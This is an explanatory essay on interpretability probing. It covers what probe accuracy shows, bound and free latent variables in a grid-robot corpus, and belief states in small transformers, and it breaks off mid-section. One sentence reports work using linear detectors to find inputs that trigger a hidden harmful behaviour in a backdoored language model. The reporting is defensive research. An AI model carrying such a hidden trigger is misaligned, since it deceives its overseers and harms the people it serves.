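# What probe accuracy reveals about a model, and which latent variables training data can determine

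## Probes, latent variables and the claims a probe score is used to support

A probe is a small model trained to predict some variable from the internal activity of a larger neural network, which stays fixed during the training. The variable may be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review or the contents of a square on a game board. If the probe predicts it well on new examples, researchers commonly conclude that the network represents the variable, or has learned it. Probing takes little compute, and it gives researchers a way to study networks that are otherwise hard to interpret because their designers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns.

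It is less clear how much a good score shows. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, describes an imagined experiment that returns a performance of 87.8 and asks whether that number is high or low, and compared with what. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) raises the same difficulty, noting that a score may reflect only what the input text already reveals, and that the same score can mean different things on different data.

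### How researchers build and score a probe

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. Most current language models are transformers, which assign each token a vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector at each position. An attention module first brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms each position separately. A probe takes the vector at a given layer and position as its input. The word "bank" starts from the same entry in the model's vocabulary whether the preceding words concern a river or a loan, but after a few layers the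 vectors for the two uses can differ.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether part of speech is readable from the sixth layer of such a model. She takes sentences in which linguists have tagged every word, runs them through the model and saves the sixth-layer vector for each word. Each vector $h$ now has a label $y$. Some of these pairs serve to train the probe, and she keeps the rest aside for scoring. A linear probe computes

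$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row for each part of speech, $b$ is a list of constants, and the softmax function turns the resulting numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the correct tags become as probable as possible, and it leaves the language model's own parameters alone. The score is usually accuracy, the share of held-out words that the probe tags correctly. For a numerical variable such as a distance, the researcher drops the softmax and reports $R^2$, the share of the variable's variance that the predictions account for.

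The term "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Alain and Bengio preferred held-out scores to training scores because of the risk of overfitting. Very large models can fit even random labels, and a probe that did so would measure nothing. Belinkov traces the practice to two slightly earlier studies, by Köhn (2015) and by Gupta and colleagues (2015), which trained classifiers on word embeddings, fixed vectors that represent a word in every context. According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what researchers could read from model activations. Early papers took a good score to show the "quality" or "readability" of a representation, or the "extractability"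 of some information, but Belinkov found that they often didn't define these terms.

A good probe score shows that a variable is easy to read from a layer, not how much information the layer contains about it. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so by the data processing inequality no layer can carry more information about a variable than the input did. Yet Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the last layer, because the information had become easier to read. They compare a picture of a lion with the same picture printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the picture. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information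 about its topic as the plain text but is useless to a reader without the key.

A variable is therefore decodable only relative to a kind of probe, meaning that a probe of that kind can predict it from the representation on examples outside the probe's training set. Besides linear probes, researchers use small multilayer perceptrons, which insert one or more nonlinear layers between $h$ and the prediction. These can detect a variable whose values lie along a curve or in scattered clusters, where a linear probe would miss it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, so a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the structure is absent. However, the more a probe can compute, the less we can infer about the network from the probe's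 success.

### Latent variables and structural causal models

Part of speech is a label that linguists add to text after it is written. Other probing studies concern latent variables, which help explain how the training data arose but do not appear in it. Researchers use structural causal models to define such a variable precisely and to specify what it would mean for its value to be different. A structural causal model is a graph of variables with a rule for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes.

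The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Leaving aside whether the gas supply is connected, the grill has a knob that runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), an igniter that someone either presses (1) or does not (0), and meat that is either on the grill (1) or off it (0). Three rules give the rest:

- Gas level = Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
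- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, then the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done, which is also a 3. In the graph, arrows run from the gas level and the igniter to the flame, and from the flame and the presence of meat to the cooking. Suppose someone keeps a log of the knob setting, the igniter, whether there was meat and how it came out. The flame explains the entries but isn't recorded, so it is a latent variable for anyone who has only the log.

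An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves every other rule in place. If a cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match, Flame = 1 replaces the rule for the flame. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. An observer who sees a low flame can normally infer that the knob is at 1, but not after this intervention, because the flame no longer depends on the knob.

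In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) consider a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each training text gives the starting grid, the final grid and the list of actions between them. The intermediate grids are latent because the text doesn't show them, but they would help with prediction. For example, if the robot is one space short of its final position before the last action, that action is probably a move forward. Training only on next-token prediction can therefore favour a model that works out the hidden grids, though it does not guarantee one.

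### Four claims

A high probe score alone establishes only that the variable is decodable from the representation. Researchers also use it to support the claims that the representation offers more than the surface of the input does, that the model acquired the variable from its training data, and that the model uses the variable.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, when a language model declines to answer a request. If a probe can predict from some layer whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this is not enough to show that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents it there.

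A probe can decode a variable from a representation that offers no more information about it than the surface of the text. "Surface" here means a declared set of simple inputs, such as the current word or the length of the sentence, which the researcher gives to a probe of the same kind for comparison. In English, for example, a word's identity usually determines its part of speech. "The" is always a determiner, and Hewitt and colleagues note that ambiguity is relatively rare. A part-of-speech probe would therefore score highly on a representation that recorded only the current word.

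A probe can also do better on a network's representation than on the raw input when the network has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. Across the layers, the probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2%, because the random layers had rearranged the pixels into a form that suited a linear classifier better. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make the general point in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, given enough random features of a suitable kind, some linear readout will recover almost any sufficiently smooth variable. This result holds in the limit of very many features, but in their simulation, which had two latent variables, a random network about 100 units wide already allowed nearly perfect recovery. Modern language models have far wider representations,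 though their variables are also far less simple.

The third claim is that the probe succeeds because of something that training on this particular data put into the representation, so the probe would have done less well on a model trained on text with different underlying rules. Even if this is true, the model may not use the variable at the place where the probe finds it. For example, a model of the robot programs might learn to track which way the robot faces, because the direction determines where the next step leads. After the last action, the direction could still be decodable from the model's activations, although no remaining token depends on it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information from earlier processing.

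The claim that a model uses a variable means that changing the variable's value in the representation would change the output accordingly. Joshi and colleagues place such claims on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung holds associations, the next holds the effects of interventions, and the highest holds counterfactuals about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Probe accuracy is evidence of an association, so it does not support the claim that the model uses the variable. In the refusal example, earlier layers might encode some other concept, perhaps the hostile tone of a prompt, that affects both the activations under study and the decision to refuse. The probe would then score well even though altering what it reads would not change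 the refusals.

Barez and colleagues make roughly this distinction in a late 2026 review. They accept probing for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information and flagging cases for closer study, but not as evidence that a model relies on a variable. They consider it most productive for generating hypotheses that researchers then test by intervention. They also ask researchers to use the simplest probe that works, report the trend across layers as well as the best score, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits. By "present" they must mean readable by the probe in question, because everything a layer contains was already in the input.

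The first claim is enough for some purposes. The review describes work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used simple linear detectors to identify inputs that trigger a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model. Such a detector has to identify those inputs correctly, and it can do so without anyone knowing how the model produces the behaviour.

### Two ways the inference can go wrong

Studies of latent variables generally cite a high probe score as evidence for the third claim, that the model learned the hidden variables behind the text while learning to predict it. This inference can fail for two separate reasons.

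A probe may compute a variable that the language model does not, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of that variable, which the model never had. Suppose a model of the robot programs represents only the starting grid and the list of actions. A sufficiently flexible probe, trained on enough labelled programs, could learn to execute the actions and output the robot's position. It would score highly even though the model's representation held only a copy of the input. A linear probe is much less able to learn such a computation, which is the usual argument for preferring one. A common check is the control task, in which researchers replace the labels with random ones to see how well a probe can score by memorising.

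The other trouble lies in the training data, which may not fix the variable at all. The log of the gas grill fits the rules given above. It fits a rival set equally well, in which the flame has only one height, 1, whenever gas flows and someone has pressed the igniter, and the gas level acts on the meat by a separate route, say by heating the grate:

- Meat cooked = Flame × Gas level × Meat on

Both sets of rules predict the same log entries for every setting of the knob and the igniter. They agree that an unlit grill has no flame, and they agree about the flame when the knob is at 1. When the grill is lit with the knob at 3, the flame is at 3 under the original rules and at 1 under the rival rules. In Jin and Rinard's terms, the flame is bound when all the candidate explanations agree on it and free when they differ. Using the kerosene to set the flame to 1 with the gas at 3 would distinguish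 the two sets of rules, because the meat would be rare under the original rules and well-done under the rival rules. An ordinary log contains no such episode, however long it runs.

A probing study of a model trained on this log would take its labels from one of the two explanations, presumably the one the researcher believed. If that is the first explanation, and the probe recovers the height of the flame perfectly, the log still cannot have taught the model the first explanation in preference to the second. The model may have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others, which happened to favour the researcher's explanation. Or the model may encode only the gas level and the igniter, both of which it needs to predict the meat under either set of rules, and the probe learned from its labels to multiply them.

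## When training data fix a latent variable and when they leave it open

The two explanations of the gas grill log give the same flame height for some entries and different heights for others, so whether the log fixes the height depends on the entry. It also depends on which explanations we consider, since a third set of rules might give a different height from both of these even with the knob at 1. Jin and Rinard's definition of bound and free outcomes requires specifying both the entry and the explanations.

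### Explanations that survive the data

The definition begins with a fixed list of variables, some visible in the text and others latent, and a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$ of structural causal models over that list. Some variables have no causes inside the model. For the robot programs, these are the starting grid and the actions. An assignment $e$ gives each of these uncaused variables a value, which specifies a single case. The rules of a model $M$ then determine everything else, including the text $M(e)$ and the value $v_M(M(e))$ of each latent variable $v$.

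The next step is to discard every model in the class that could not have generated the training data, which leaves a subset $\mathcal{M}|_{\text{train}}$. The outcome of $v$ in case $e$ is free if two of the surviving models disagree about it:

$$\exists\, M, M' \in \mathcal{M}|_{\text{train}} : \; v_M(M(e)) \neq v_{M'}(M'(e))$$

The outcome is bound if all surviving candidates give the same result. If even one gives a different result, the outcome is free, however contrived that candidate's rules are, because the definition doesn't assign probabilities to the candidates.

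Jin and Rinard illustrate this with a program in which the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. Suppose the first command instead makes the robot jump to a random location, and the second brings it back, puts down the marker and then turns it right. The final grid is the same as under the ordinary rules, but the grid after the first command is different. If this program were the entire training corpus, nobody could tell from the data which rules applied. Strictly, the jump would have to lead to one particular square, because the definition assumes that the text and the model together determine each latent value. If the rules make a hidden state random, the text may determine only a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states.

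Learning theory has a similar definition. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines a version space as the set of hypotheses that give the correct label to every labelled example. It divides all possible inputs into an agreement region and a disagreement region, depending on whether those hypotheses all give the same label. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), the disagreement region is important in many active learning algorithms, which select the examples to be labelled. In that setting, a training example never lies in the disagreement region, because the learner has seen its label. A latent variable has no recorded label, so its value can be free even in a case from the training data, as it is in every lit entry in the grill log with the knob at 3.

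Boundness is also narrower than identifiability, which usually concerns a whole model or one of its components. In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) call a class of models strongly identifiable if any two models in it that imply the same distribution of observations are the same model. Two models of a tabletop, however, might store a red block and a blue block in opposite slots and still make identical predictions. Kori and Russo consider strong identifiability too strict for most purposes, so they also define identifiability up to an equivalence, which ignores such differences. A rule may not be identifiable in either sense even though many of the single outcomes it produces are bound.

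### Positions on a ring

Suppose a counter is at one of four positions, numbered 0 to 3 and arranged in a ring. A program is a sequence of identical "step" commands, and each training text gives the starting position, the program and the final position. The true rule is that a step adds 1, with a step from 3 leading back to 0. Every program in the data has an even number of steps.

A two-step program that starts at 0 ends at 2 whether each step adds 1 or subtracts 1. The counter passes through 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the position after one step is free. Longer programs of even length don't determine it either, because every pair of steps takes the counter to the opposite side of the ring under both rules. The position is therefore bound after an even number of steps and free after an odd number.

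Adding one program of odd length is enough to eliminate the rule that subtracts 1. If the counter starts at 0 and ends at 3 after three steps, that rule is wrong, because it would have given 1. The training data now fix the counter's value at every position, including the intermediate positions in all the even-length programs, even though those texts haven't changed.

On a ring of five, the two-step programs are enough by themselves. Subtracting 1 twice takes the counter from 0 to 3, while adding 1 twice takes it to 2, so the final positions distinguish the two rules. If a step moves the counter $k$ places around a ring of $N$, the two-step data require

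$$2k \equiv 2 \pmod N$$

For $N = 4$, the solutions are $k = 1$ and $k = 3$, where adding 3 is the same as subtracting 1. For $N = 5$, the only solution is $k = 1$. In general, the number of rules of this kind that fit the data is the greatest common divisor of $N$ and all the program lengths in the data.

These results assume that a step does the same thing every time. Under that assumption, even if the hypothesis class includes every function from positions to positions, data covering every starting position still leave only two possible rules on the ring of four and one on the ring of five. If a step's effect may depend on its place in the program, the data do not determine the position after one step. On the ring of five, the first step could rearrange the positions in any of 120 ways, and the second could undo the rearrangement and add 2. Adding a three-step program would not help, because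 it would determine only where the third step leads from the position after two steps.

Statisticians meet the same problem when they observe a process only occasionally. The motivating example in *Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times* (Aurouet and Patilea, 2025) is the circulation of banknotes. If a matrix $P$ holds the probabilities of moving between regions in one unit of time, then $P^\ell$ holds the probabilities for $\ell$ units, and recovering $P$ from sightings $\ell$ units apart means taking an $\ell$-th root. The root may not exist, may contain entries that cannot be probabilities, or may not be unique. The ring of four has more than one valid root, since both step rules are square roots of the same two-step matrix. To obtain a single answer, Aurouet and Patilea assume, among other things, that the eigenvalues of the observed matrix lie away from the negative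 numbers. The two-step matrix for the ring of four violates this condition because it has an eigenvalue of $-1$.

With numerical series, sometimes only a sign remains undetermined. Let $x_t = a x_{t-1} + e_t$, where $e_t$ is a random shock, and suppose that we see $x$ only at every second step. The data then determine $a^2$, but $a$ could be positive or negative. Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2017), in *Identifiability and Estimation of Structural Vector Autoregressive Models*, restate a theorem by Gong and colleagues showing that, for several interacting series with non-Gaussian shocks, only signs of this sort remain undetermined. An added assumption can determine them, as the odd-length program did on the ring. One such assumption is that each series influences itself positively. Another is that the shocks are asymmetric, because the sign of $a$ then affects how asymmetric the combined shock over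 two steps is.

### The grid-world corpus

Jin and Rinard generated their training corpus with Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid with obstacles and markers (*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, 2024). They used five actions: move forward, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. Each program is a list of 6 to 10 of these actions, without loops or conditions. For each of 500,000 random programs, they drew five random starting grids of 8 by 8 squares and ran the program on each. The training text gives the five starting grids and the five final grids, with one token for each square, and then the program, but it omits the intermediate states.

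They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on this corpus, so it had no other source of information about Karel. The robot covers any markers on its own square, so even the final grid does not fully describe the state. However, their probes read only the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocks its way, none of which depends on the covered markers.

Jin and Rinard already worried in this study that a model could succeed by recall. For an eight-action program, the corpus might contain another program made up of just the first seven actions and give its final state, so the model might have seen the state after the seventh action. But no program in the corpus has fewer than six actions, so a model could not have looked up the first five states of any program this way. Their probes recovered these states with better than trivial accuracy, which they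 took as evidence that the model did more than retrieve.

*Latent Causal Probing* turns this division into one between bound and free outcomes. Its hypothesis class contains all Markovian causal models over the variables, where "Markovian" means only that the causal graph has no cycles. The paper assumes that the training data cover every combination of starting grid and actions. Here $s_i$ is the state after $i$ actions. The states $s_6$ to $s_{10}$ are then bound. For any starting grid and any seven actions, for example, some training text shows $s_7$ as the final grid, so every model consistent with the training data has to reproduce it. The states $s_1$ to $s_5$ and $s_{11}$ to $s_{15}$ are free because no training program is short or long enough to end there.

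Jin and Rinard give two inconsistent ranges for program length. They describe and draw a corpus with programs of 6 to 10 actions, but their account of the experiment gives lengths "between 5 and 9". If the range were 5 to 9, $s_5$ would be bound and $s_{10}$ free. Only the range from 6 to 10 fits their classification of the states, and *Emergent Representations* also uses that range.

### Assumptions behind the division

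The corpus covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations of programs and grids. There are $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, possible programs of ten actions. If a fifth of the 500,000 programs have this length, the corpus contains about 1% of them, each with five starting grids out of an enormous number. (The later paper puts the number of programs at one million, which would raise the share to about 2%.) If the class included every acyclic model, the outcome for almost any new grid and program would be undetermined, because some model that fits the corpus would have rules that go wrong in exactly that case. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) describes the same difficulty in recovering a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that diverge on other inputs. Its method uses a language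 model to estimate which programs are likely, then chooses further inputs to test.

A class can also be too narrow. If it contains only one model, every outcome is bound and the distinction is meaningless. Jin and Rinard see this difficulty with variables such as part of speech, which do not cause the text the way a program state causes a final grid. They ask what the data would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. Without an answer, we have no alternative model to put in the class.

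Even complete coverage would not fix the states $s_6$ to $s_{10}$ in every program. The robot could move through a mirror image of its grid until the last action, which would also flip everything back. All the final grids would be the same as under the ordinary rules, but the state after seven actions would be normal in a seven-action program and mirrored in a ten-action program. This alternative has arrows in its graph from later actions to earlier states, but they create no cycle, so it belongs to the stated class. Ruling it out requires assuming that the state after seven actions is the same whether or not the program continues. Computers run programs this way, and hardly anyone would object to the assumption, but it comes from the researcher rather than the corpus.

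The data would fix the free states too under the slightly stronger assumption that each state depends only on the previous state and the current action, by the same rule at every step. Suppose two training programs start from the same grid. One turns the robot right and then left, three times over, and ends with the original grid. The other makes the same six turns and then moves forward, so its final grid shows what a forward move does to the original grid. If the data cover all the combinations, a learner can make the same comparison for every grid and every action, and so work out the complete rule. It could then apply the rule once to obtain $s_1$ or fifteen times to obtain $s_{15}$, so the data would determine every state that the probes read.

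The early and late states are thus free only if we allow that an action might have different effects at different places in a program. A model that gets these states right behaves as though each action has the same effect everywhere. This is still a finding about the model, since the training objective rewards correct predictions and does not require a uniform rule. But it may be less surprising than the word "free" suggests, because transformers apply the same weights at every position in the text, which may incline them towards uniform rules from the start.

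The two groups of free states also differ in what the model processed during training. It processed the opening actions of every training program, and only the states at those points were missing from the text. It never processed an eleventh action. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on 16-line programs did well on programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer was on the second line or later. If the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply at lengths other than 16, because the model relied on a shortcut that did not work at those lengths. A probe might similarly do badly on $s_{11}$ to $s_{15}$ because the model handles long programs poorly, whatever rule it has learned for the actions.

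### Training and scoring a probe on bound or free cases

After dividing the cases, a researcher can train a probe on either group and score it on new cases from either group. Jin and Rinard name and interpret each of these four designs. Training and scoring on the same group measures "knowledge", the information the probe can extract from the representations. Training on one group and scoring on the other measures a "bias", because the probe succeeds only if what it learned from one group's representations also holds in the other.

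The ring of four shows what each design can detect. Two hypothetical models are trained on the even-length programs. Both represent the counter's position after every step, and they always use the same code for a given position. One model adds 1 at each step and the other subtracts 1. The researcher believes that a step adds 1 and labels the cases accordingly. The bound cases are the positions after an even number of steps, and the free cases are the positions after an odd number. The table shows how an ideal probe would score if it could only translate the code into labels.

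| Probe trained on | Probe scored on | Jin and Rinard's name | Model that adds 1 | Model that subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Bound | Deductive knowledge | 100% | 100% |
| Bound | Free | Inductive bias (inference) | 100% | 0% |
| Free | Bound | Deductive bias (consistency) | 100% | 0% |
| Free | Free | Inductive knowledge | 100% | 100% |

After an even number of steps, both models represent the counter at the same position, so a probe trained on these cases learns the correct code for either model. After an odd number, the model that subtracts 1 represents the counter on the opposite side of the ring from the label, and the probe gets every case wrong. A probe trained on that model's odd steps learns to output the position opposite the one represented, so it is right about other odd steps and wrong about all the even ones.

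A high score from a probe trained on bound cases and tested on free ones therefore provides evidence that an ordinary probe score does not. Both rules predict the final positions of even-length programs perfectly, so the data gave no reason to adopt one over the other. If the probe still recovers the researcher's values in the free cases, then the model's inductive biases, which might come from its architecture or training procedure, favoured the researcher's rule. Training and testing the probe on free cases can't show this, because the probe can learn that rule from the labels.

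The probe may also be biased toward one rule. Just as a flexible probe might learn to execute the robot's actions, it might learn from the even-length cases to add the number of steps to the starting position, and keep doing so when the number is odd. It would then score well on the free cases even if the model used neither rule. Jin and Rinard try to remove the probe's contribution with a baseline whose labels come from altered rules. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model could follow the researcher's rule but represent the results differently in cases the probe wasn't trained on.

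"Inductive bias" fits best of the four names, provided the bias belongs to the model and not the probe. "Deductive knowledge" is too strong. A person who knew the data and the hypothesis class could deduce the bound outcomes, but the model might recall them, or generalise from similar programs as it would for the free ones. The corpus contains so few of the longer programs that the model must often generalise even for bound states. Jin and Rinard's own gloss on "deductive bias", "consistency", is clearer than the term itself, because the design tests whether a way of reading the representations that works on free cases also gives the right values where the data determine them.

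"Inductive knowledge" is the hardest to defend, because in the free cases the data support the researcher's labels no more than the rival ones. The model that subtracts 1 would get a perfect score for supposedly knowing that a step adds 1.

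## What predicting the next token requires a model to track

On the ring of four, the model that subtracts 1 predicts every final position correctly, even though it has the wrong position after every odd number of steps. Perfect prediction therefore requires a model only to separate contexts that have different futures, not to track the true hidden state. If two contexts give the same probability to every continuation, a model can treat them as one and predict equally well.

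The robot and the ring follow fixed rules. When a source involves chance, the text may determine only a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The simplest such source is a hidden Markov model. At each step, it emits a token and moves to its next hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For a reader who knows these probabilities, the belief state contains everything the preceding tokens reveal about future tokens.

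### Updating a belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, take their account of beliefs from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief, the belief after seeing $x$ is

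$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator gives the probability of seeing $x$ and arriving in each state. The denominator is the total probability of $x$, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one.

One example is the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random bit. State S0 always emits 0 and leads to S1, S1 always emits 1 and leads to SR, and SR emits either bit with equal probability and leads back to S0. A reader who joins at an unknown point in the cycle initially assigns probability 1/3 to each state.

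Suppose the first token is 1. S1 always emits a 1, SR does so half the time and S0 never does. The source has moved either from S1 to SR, with weight 1/3, or from SR to S0, with weight 1/6. Rescaling gives the belief (1/3, 0, 2/3) over S0, S1 and SR. If the second token is 0, the source has moved either from S0 to S1, with weight 1/3, or from SR to S0, with weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. These are equally likely, so the belief after "10" is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

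If the tokens arrive in the other order, the first 0 gives the belief (1/3, 2/3, 0). The 1 that follows can only have come from S1, so the source must now be in SR, and the belief after "01" is (0, 0, 1).

| Context | Possible hidden states | Belief over (S0, S1, SR) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Token after that, if the next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" | S0, S1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1 |
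| "01" | SR | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |

After either "10" or "01", the next token is 0 with probability 1/2. If it is 0, the token after it depends on which context came first. After "100" the source must be in S1 and emits a 1, while after "010" it must be in S0 and emits a 0. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would therefore lose information it needs one step later.

### Three targets for a probe

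A researcher could train a probe on this process to predict the true hidden state, the belief state or the next-token distribution, and the same score would mean something different in each case.

No probe can fully recover the true hidden state, because the text doesn't determine it. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states and six tokens, and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. With the clearest tokens, the best possible guess of the current state would be right 55.7% of the time, and a linear probe was right 55.1% of the time. With the least clear tokens, the probe was right only 37.0% of the time, but this was close to the maximum of 38.0%.

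A well-trained model has to compute the next-token distribution to produce its output, so finding that distribution near the last layer is unsurprising.

The belief state determines the next-token distribution and may contain more information than that distribution does. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) isolate this extra information in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*. For example, going from the second belief in the table to the first changes the state probabilities by (1/2, 1/2, −1). The three states emit a 0 with probabilities 1, 0 and 1/2, so the chance of a 0 changes by 1/2 + 0 − 1/2 = 0. Li and colleagues call such a difference invisible to the next token. Only differences of this kind can show that a model tracks beliefs and not merely its next prediction.

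### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested for belief states with two hidden Markov models. The first, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. In their version, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Because every letter is an unreliable sign of the state, a reader's belief about the state keeps shifting. We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the beliefs produced by all possible contexts form a fractal.

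They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 text and recorded its residual stream, the vector of 64 numbers that each layer adds to. The probe was an ordinary linear regression from each context's activations to the correct belief. At the last layer, its predictions closely matched the fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might arrange almost any points into a chosen shape, so Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the contexts and refitted it. The fractal disappeared, and the regression placed every context near the centre of the triangle. With the original beliefs restored, a regression fitted to only 20% of the contexts still predicted the beliefs for the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training as the regression error fell, so the architecture and the random initial weights do not account for all of it.

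However, Mess3 cannot separate beliefs from next-token predictions. Given its transition probabilities, the chance that the next token is A is about 0.114 + 0.659$b_A$, where $b_A$ is the belief in the state that favours A. The same holds for B and C, so the three token probabilities determine the belief. A model that predicts Mess3 well must therefore have the belief in its last layer in some form. The experiment shows that this form is close to linear.

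In X's experiments, a linear probe recovered beliefs from the trained transformers with an $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on how clear the tokens were. But a probe on an untrained transformer of the same design did about as well, and so did one that received only the last four tokens. In those sources, recent tokens already contain most of the belief in a form that a linear probe can use. This explanation is less complete for Mess3, given the training-time control, but Shai and colleagues did not test a probe on the last few tokens.

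Their second source, Random-Random-XOR, does have different beliefs that give the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. A reader who has just seen the first bit of a triple, and knows it was the first, gives even odds on the second whether the first was 0 or 1. The reader still needs a different belief in each case, because the first bit helps determine the third. The process has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs, many of which share a next-token prediction.

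Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the model's representations for each pair of beliefs. They compared these distances with those between the correct beliefs and those between the correct next-token distributions. The belief distances accounted for the representation distances far better, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 against 0.31. The comparison appears to use representations already projected by the regression, which was fitted to predict beliefs, and this favors beliefs. But no such projection could have worked if the model had kept only its next-token predictions.

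In this experiment no single layer represented the beliefs well, and the regression succeeded only on the concatenated activations of all the layers. Shai and colleagues expected the last layer to lose distinctions that don't affect the next token, but no earlier layer held the full geometry either. No part of a transformer reads the concatenated activations, since each layer reads only the residual stream at that point. The result is good evidence that the network as a whole retains the information, but weaker evidence that it has a belief state anywhere its later layers could use.

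### Why a model retains what the next token doesn't need

The usual argument is that a distinction that doesn't affect the next prediction may affect a later one, as in the Zero-One-Random process. For a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps only a running state, it is a theorem that optimal prediction requires the state to retain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and recompute the belief when it needs it. Shai and colleagues therefore present the claim for transformers as a hypothesis, and they cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So the task doesn't require linear belief states, although training tends to produce them.

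In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) ask which part of the training signal produces features that seem unnecessary for predicting the next token. They call a feature useless at a position if the next token can be predicted optimally without it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error at every position, and this can affect a feature in three ways. The feature may help predict the next token ("direct learning"). It may help prediction at a later position, which reads it through attention ("pre-caching"). Or it may be learned because it is useful at other positions, and also appear at this one because a transformer applies the same weights everywhere ("circuit sharing").

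Rofin and colleagues blocked the last two routes, pre-caching and circuit sharing, in small models to test their contribution. In one task, the first half of each text is random, and the second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the letter A in the first half. Knowing whether the previous token was A doesn't help the model predict the random half, but the model needs that information to predict the second half. Probes recovered this feature less well from models trained without one of the routes, and worst from models trained without both. Models trained without pre-caching couldn't learn the task.

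Rofin and colleagues then trained a transformer on random games of Othello, in which the legal moves depend on the state of the board. On each turn, some squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than the relevant ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The researchers retraced the training run to estimate how much each route had pushed the model towards representing each square. For the irrelevant squares, the direct route's contribution was indistinguishable from zero, while the other two routes' contributions were positive. This would explain why probes can still read these squares, and it fits reports that Othello models tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

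The evidence from these small models is strong because it combines blocked training with measurements over a whole training run. The results for ordinary language are less simple. In models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the prediction loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but parts of speech and grammatical relations remained about as easy to decode. Direct learning was apparently enough for simple syntax. For Gemma 2, a pretrained model, Rofin and colleagues could only estimate the routes from the finished network. The features that mattered most for later positions contributed less than others to a linear forecast of future tokens. A probe that decodes future tokens may therefore use features that serve the present prediction and also happen to be useful later.

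### How attention approximates a belief update

Belief updating is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before it, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention module could do instead. It can start from the long-run probability of each hidden state and add a separate correction for each token seen so far:

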